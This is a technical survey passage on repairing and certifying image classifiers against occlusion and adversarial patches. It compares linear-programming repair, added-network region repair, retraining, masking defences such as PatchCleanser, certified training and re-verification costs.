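Repairing a network means changing it to remove known failures while preserving its other behaviour as far as possible. Guo and colleagues suggested using OccRob's counterexamples for this but left it to future work, and nobody appears to have published such an experiment since. The evidence therefore comes from repairs of other failures, mostly whole-image noise and ordinary mistakes, and from research on training networks with masked images.

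Repair usually runs as a loop:

1. Find an occlusion that changes the label, using a verifier or an attack.
2. Confirm it by running the network on the stored image.
3. Give the occluded image its correct label, leaving out images in which the occlusion hides too much to tell.
4. Change the network so that it produces this label.
5. Verify the changed network, and go back to step 2 if the verifier finds another counterexample.

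Repairs differ in what they guarantee. A point repair guarantees the right label only for the listed counterexamples. A region repair guarantees it for every allowed change to the listed original images. Retraining guarantees nothing, but it can make the network more reliable, including on images that weren't listed.

A region repair is probably harder to find than a counterexample. It requires new weights for which every allowed occlusion leaves the label unchanged, and even checking a proposed set of weights is a full verification problem. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that finding such weights, when they come from a finite list of values, is in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP, and conjectures that it is as hard as any problem in that class.

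### Point repair by linear programming

The toy network that reads a 4 × 4 picture of a 7 shows how a point repair works. Label 7 scores 3, the sum of three white pixels in the top row. Label 2 scores 3.5d, where d is the value of the bottom-left pixel, so a patch that whitens that pixel changes the label to 2.

Lowering the weight on d from 3.5 to 2.9 fixes this image. But suppose the network also has to classify a 2 whose top and bottom rows are white. Label 7 scores 3 for that image too. The repair lowers label 2's score from 3.5 to 2.9, so the network now misclassifies an image it used to get right.

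To protect the 2, the repair has to include it as a condition. Call the first three pixels of the bottom row d, e and f, and let label 2 score w₁d + w₂e + w₃f, with weights that start at 3.5, 0 and 0. If the correct label has to win by at least 0.1, the conditions are

w₁ ≤ 2.9 for the occluded 7

w₁ + w₂ + w₃ ≥ 3.1 for the 2

and the aim is to make |w₁ − 3.5| + |w₂| + |w₃| as small as possible. This is a linear program. The smallest possible total change is 0.8: w₁ drops to 2.9, and the other two weights share an increase of 0.2.

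Suppose the solver gives the whole 0.2 to e. Both listed images now get the right label, but a 2 × 2 patch can whiten d and e together, which gives label 2 a score of 3.1. Verifying again finds this second counterexample, which adds the condition w₁ + w₂ ≤ 2.9. The next solution puts the 0.2 on f instead. No 2 × 2 window covers both d and f, so label 2 can't score more than 2.9 on this 7, and the bottom positions are safe.

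This repair can still fail on a slightly different picture. If the three top pixels have a brightness of 0.95 instead of 1, label 7 scores 2.85, and whitening d changes the label again.

In a deeper network, the same method works directly on the last layer, because for a given image the hidden units' outputs are fixed and the scores are linear in the last layer's weights. Changing an earlier layer is harder, since it can switch later ReLUs on or off. PRDNN, Sotoudeh and Thakur's 2021 repair method, avoids this by using the original weights to determine which ReLUs are active, so the scores stay linear in the weights being repaired.

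Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, tested PRDNN against several alternatives, using whole-image noise rather than occlusions. In one experiment, an attack produced 1,000 digit images that a convolutional network misclassified, changing each pixel by at most 0.1. The alternatives included APRNN, a later method that also uses linear programming; TRADES, which retrains the network on attacked images; and PatchPro, the team's own region-repair method.

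| Method | Listed images fixed | Other known failures near the same originals fixed | Originals that withstood a new attack | Loss of accuracy on clean images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN | 100% | 90.3% | 0% | 2.4 points | 493 seconds |
| APRNN | 100% | 48.7% | 0% | 0.2 points | 1,526 seconds |
| TRADES | 92.8% | 94.7% | 70.1% | 0.5 points | 80 seconds |
| PatchPro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 700 seconds |

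PRDNN fixed every listed image and nine tenths of the other known failures, but another attack on the repaired network found new failures around every original image. After a point repair for occlusion, the network could likewise fail at the next window position or with slightly different pixel values. The loss of accuracy on clean images also varied widely. On a small fully connected network with the same amount of noise, PRDNN lowered this accuracy by 42 to 71 percentage points.

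PRDNN can repair a whole region by imposing conditions at the region's corners, but a 5 × 5 multiform occlusion has about 34 million corners for each position. For a uniform occlusion in a fixed position, the possible images lie on a single line, and conditions at the ends of each segment where the network is linear would be enough. Linear programming therefore looks more practical for repairing a network against uniform occlusions than against multiform ones.

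### Region repair with added network parts

PatchPro leaves the network N unchanged and adds a small network Pᵢ for each listed original input xᵢ. (The paper calls these small networks "patches", as in software patches.) A switch turns Pᵢ on when the input x lies in the region around xᵢ, and the scores there become N(x) + Pᵢ(x).

To train an added part, PatchPro uses bound propagation to calculate how far each wrong label could score above the correct one anywhere in the region. The training loss is

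Σ max(0, upper bound on the wrong label's lead),

summed over the wrong labels. Once this loss reaches zero, no wrong label can overtake the correct one anywhere in the region, so successful training also produces a proof. If the loss stays above zero, PatchPro splits the region in two along the pixel that affects the loss most, which gives tighter bounds, and continues training.

The method proved the three digit-recognition networks correct on every listed region without reducing clean accuracy, but the guarantee is narrow. A region contains only images that differ from a stored original by at most 0.1 per pixel, or 0.3 in the most generous setting. Another photograph of the same traffic sign would probably fall outside the region, because moving the camera slightly changes many pixels by more than that.

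For images outside these regions, PatchPro turns on all the parts whose listed originals have the label that the unrepaired network gives the image. On two networks for CIFAR-10, 93.4% and 88.3% of test images withstood attack, equal to the networks' accuracy on clean images. These results overstate the protection, because the test chose the parts from the clean image and kept them on while the attack altered it. In use, PatchPro would have only the altered image, and if the attack had changed the unrepaired network's label, it would turn on the parts for the wrong label. Chi and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose first detecting attacked images and estimating their true labels.

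The CIFAR-10 repairs also have no proof. To handle larger networks, PatchPro attaches its parts near the end of the network and estimates the region there from a sample of attacks, so the estimate may miss some of the region.

The method could be adapted to occlusion by adding up the bounds for all 576 positions of a 5 × 5 window. The switch would then have to check that the incoming image matches a stored original everywhere outside one window. This check is possible for a digital test image, but two photographs never match pixel for pixel, so the repair would be of little use against real stickers.

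Later papers extend guaranteed repair to other problems, including text models in *WARP* (2026), fairness in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) and control systems in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026).

### Retraining

Retraining performed best in the broadest recent comparison of repair methods. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 methods on five image classifiers. The failures to be repaired were ordinary misclassified images, with no occlusion or attack. On average, methods that retrained the whole network raised accuracy by 0.17%, those that changed particular layers lowered it by 0.50%, and those that changed individual units lowered it by 1.01%.

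These gains are tiny, and they came with side effects. HUDD, a retraining method that groups failures by their heat maps and trains on typical examples from each group, ranked among the best for both accuracy and the share of errors fixed, but last of the 16 for resistance to adversarial attacks. On one dataset, another retraining method, Editable Training, introduced mistakes on 12.45% of the test images, all of which the network had previously classified correctly. A repair report should count new mistakes separately, because a change in overall accuracy can hide them.

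HUDD's grouping might also work for occlusions. A position map often has many failing cells next to each other, and training on a few examples from each cluster would probably improve the network more than training on hundreds from the same spot.

Adversarial training builds the search for failures into the training itself. It looks for the weights θ that minimise

average over training images of [ max over allowed occlusions x′ of loss(θ, x′, correct label) ].

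Each training step first searches for a harmful occlusion of the current image and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the occluded image. Because each search uses the latest weights, if occlusion starts causing failures at a new position, those failures can also become training examples.

In 2019, *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* applied this idea to small rectangles whose contents are chosen to cause misclassification. The resulting networks resisted three well-known physical attacks, while adversarial training against whole-image noise gave only limited protection. Training examples should therefore resemble the change that the network has to withstand, which favors occlusions over the noise used in most verification research.

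Training with random occlusions is simpler and older than training with counterexamples, and its benefits are easy to miss. *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification* (2019) discusses why earlier attempts had not improved test results. One hypothesis was that the networks had become better at handling occlusion, but the test images contained none. The study also found that more powerful networks could benefit from much larger occlusions during training than weaker networks could.

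### Masking the image instead of repairing the network

Masking defences leave the classifier unchanged and run it on several partly covered copies of the image. The best-known is PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022), which guarantees the correct answer for certain images whatever a patch contains.

For a 5 × 5 patch on a 32 × 32 image, the defence can use 36 black masks of 9 × 9 pixels, placed five pixels apart so that every possible patch lies completely under at least one of them. It then decides on a label as follows:

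1. Run the classifier with each mask in turn. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority and add every possible second mask. If the label never changes, return it.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the majority label.

The guarantee applies if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under all 666 combinations of one or two masks. Suppose somebody then adds a patch that mask m covers. The classifier still gives the correct label under m, with or without a second mask. A wrong label under any other mask can't pass step 2, because adding m restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the majority, step 3 returns it; otherwise, m passes step 2.

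Checking 666 black occlusions therefore covers infinitely many patch patterns. However, the guarantee applies to the classifier and the masking procedure together, and the classifier alone may still fail.

The classifier also has to recognise the object with two parts of the picture masked, and ordinary training doesn't prepare it for that. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that PatchCleanser, used with a normally trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, could guarantee the right answer for only 4.8% of 2,000 traffic signs. On a smaller network, the error rate was about 3% with a mask at the border and 50–59% with a mask over the centre, and PatchCleanser could not guarantee the right answer for any of the 651 speed-limit signs.

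They then trained the classifiers on signs covered by random pairs of the same masks, choosing central masks more often. For the ResNet-50, the share of signs with a guarantee rose to 60.0%, while accuracy on clean images with the defence on fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. When an attack placed a patch at a random position, the defended network's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 85.7% with the new training. The normally trained network had scored 76.6% without the defence, so masking had slightly lowered its accuracy under attack.

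Saxena and colleagues don't give a separate figure for speed-limit signs after the training, so it's unclear how much it helped with them. The other signs make up 67% of the sample, so the network could reach 60.0% without a guarantee for a single speed-limit sign. A network trained to answer "30" when the masks hide the number may also learn to guess.

PatchCleanser's guarantee is also established beforehand, on a clean image with a known label, but a camera in use may photograph a sign that already has a sticker on it. *MRCert* (2026) addresses certification for such images. Other defences guarantee only that they will raise an alarm. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends that guarantee to images that the classifier gets wrong or labels differently under different masks, which earlier detection methods could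 not cover well.

### Certified training

Certified training changes the classifier but doesn't need counterexamples either. Chiang and colleagues' defence against patches uses a simple kind of bound propagation called interval bound propagation. If a unit's inputs lie between l and u, the lowest possible value before its ReLU is

Σ (positive weights × l) + Σ (negative weights × u) + b,

and swapping l and u gives the highest. At the end, training uses the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible scores for the others. If the correct label wins even then, the image is certified for that window position.

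These extreme scores may not be able to occur together, as in the toy network with two ReLUs. Certified training therefore also guards against spurious failures, which is probably part of why it lowers accuracy.

The loss of accuracy was large in Chiang and colleagues' results. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) lists them beside later defences. For patches covering 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, interval training gave 47.8% accuracy on clean images and 30.8% certified accuracy, which is the share of images that are both correct and guaranteed. PatchCleanser, a masking defence, reached 97.5% and 84.3% with a specially trained ResNet. The comparison favours PatchCleanser because the ResNet was a large network already trained on other photographs. However, a network trained with intervals needs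 only one run per image, while PatchCleanser needs at least 36 with this set of masks and sometimes hundreds.

### Verifying again

Any change to a network's weights can invalidate earlier proofs, including proofs for images that weren't involved in the repair. Rechecking an old counterexample takes only one run of the network. Keeping them all makes sense because later training can bring an old failure back.

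Proofs take much longer to redo. OccRob needed about two minutes for a typical robust image, and a network may have thousands of proofs. How much of the earlier work remains valid depends on which part of the network the repair changed. In bound propagation, the limits for each layer depend only on the layers before it. After a repair to the last layer, the hidden layers' limits therefore still hold, and the verifier only has to recompute the scores. With PatchPro, old proofs still hold wherever the added parts are switched off.

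Some verifiers also reuse proofs through "templates", which are ranges of values at an intermediate layer for which the verifier has already proved what label the network gives. If a new query's values at that layer fall within the range, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. For a seven-layer network with a template after layer 2, this saves at most 5/7 of the work on each matching query, or about 36% overall if half of the queries match. Das and colleagues found that the benefit varies widely and that templates can even slow verification down. Their method of placing templates was on average 1.13 times faster than an earlier one on few-pixel problems. A template stays valid if a repair changes only the layers before it, but the verifier must prove it again if any later layer changes.

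The final check has to use the weights that will be deployed. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, repair tools usually search over continuous weights and then round them. Coarse rounding would break the repaired toy network. If it could store only multiples of 0.5, the weight of 2.9 would become 3 and the weight of 0.2 would become 0. Both the occluded 7 and the real 2 would then end in a tie.

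### When an exact counterexample is worth its cost

The closest evidence comes from training for PatchCleanser. Saha and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the two masks for each training image. An exhaustive search tries all 666 combinations and picks the one with the highest loss. A greedy search tries each of the 36 masks alone, keeps the one with the highest loss, and then looks for the worst second mask to add, which takes 71 runs in total. The third method uses a Grad-CAM heat map to cover the most important regions. The table gives certified accuracy for a ResNet against patches covering 2.4% of the image. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 labels, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

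| Choice of masks in training | Extra runs per image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 73.8% | 48.9% | 50.4% |
| Heat map | 4 | 76.2% | 51.7% | 49.5% |
| Greedy search | 71 | 84.9% | 61.8% | 69.5% |
| Exhaustive search | 666 | 85.1% | 62.5% | 69.3% |

Training on harmful masks worked much better than training on random ones, but training on the worst pair was barely better than training on the pair found by greedy search. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, training a vision transformer with masks from a faster version of the greedy search raised certified accuracy from 58.1% to 62.3% for patches covering 3% of the image, but lowered clean accuracy from 83.1% to 82.0%.

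A solver would be far too slow to supply training data on this scale. OccRob took about 27 seconds to find a 5 × 5 multiform counterexample for a traffic sign. Finding one for each of the 26,640 training signs that Saxena and colleagues used would take more than eight days. Adversarial training needs new counterexamples on every pass through the data, so 30 passes would take about eight months. The solver's first counterexample may also be much milder than the one an attack would find by maximising the loss.

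Exact counterexamples are more useful late in the process, when attacks no longer find anything. Further training with the same attack might never reveal the failures that the attack misses, such as those PGD missed on Tjeng and colleagues' digit networks. Anyone who wants a proof has to run a verifier at this stage, so its counterexamples require no extra computation. Exact counterexamples may also be worth the time they take to find for a short list of important images, such as one clean picture of each traffic sign.

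None of this settles whether occlusions from a solver would make better training data than occlusions from an attack, since Saha and colleagues searched only a finite set of black masks. A direct test could start from OccRob's medium-sized traffic-sign network and retrain copies of it with four kinds of extra images:

- random multiform occlusions;
- occlusions found by an attack;
- occlusions found by OccRob;
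- occlusions found by an attack, with OccRob searching only the images on which the attack fails.

Each copy should get the same number of extra images and training steps, and a second round should instead give each method the same computing time. OccRob could then check every copy on about 400 new signs, enough for a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of robust images. At two minutes per sign, this would take roughly 13 hours per copy. The test should also record clean accuracy, new mistakes, time-outs, and failures at window sizes not used in training. The training should be repeated from several random starting points. If adding OccRob's counterexamples to the attack's brings no improvement, it would be better to train with the attack and use the solver only for the final check.
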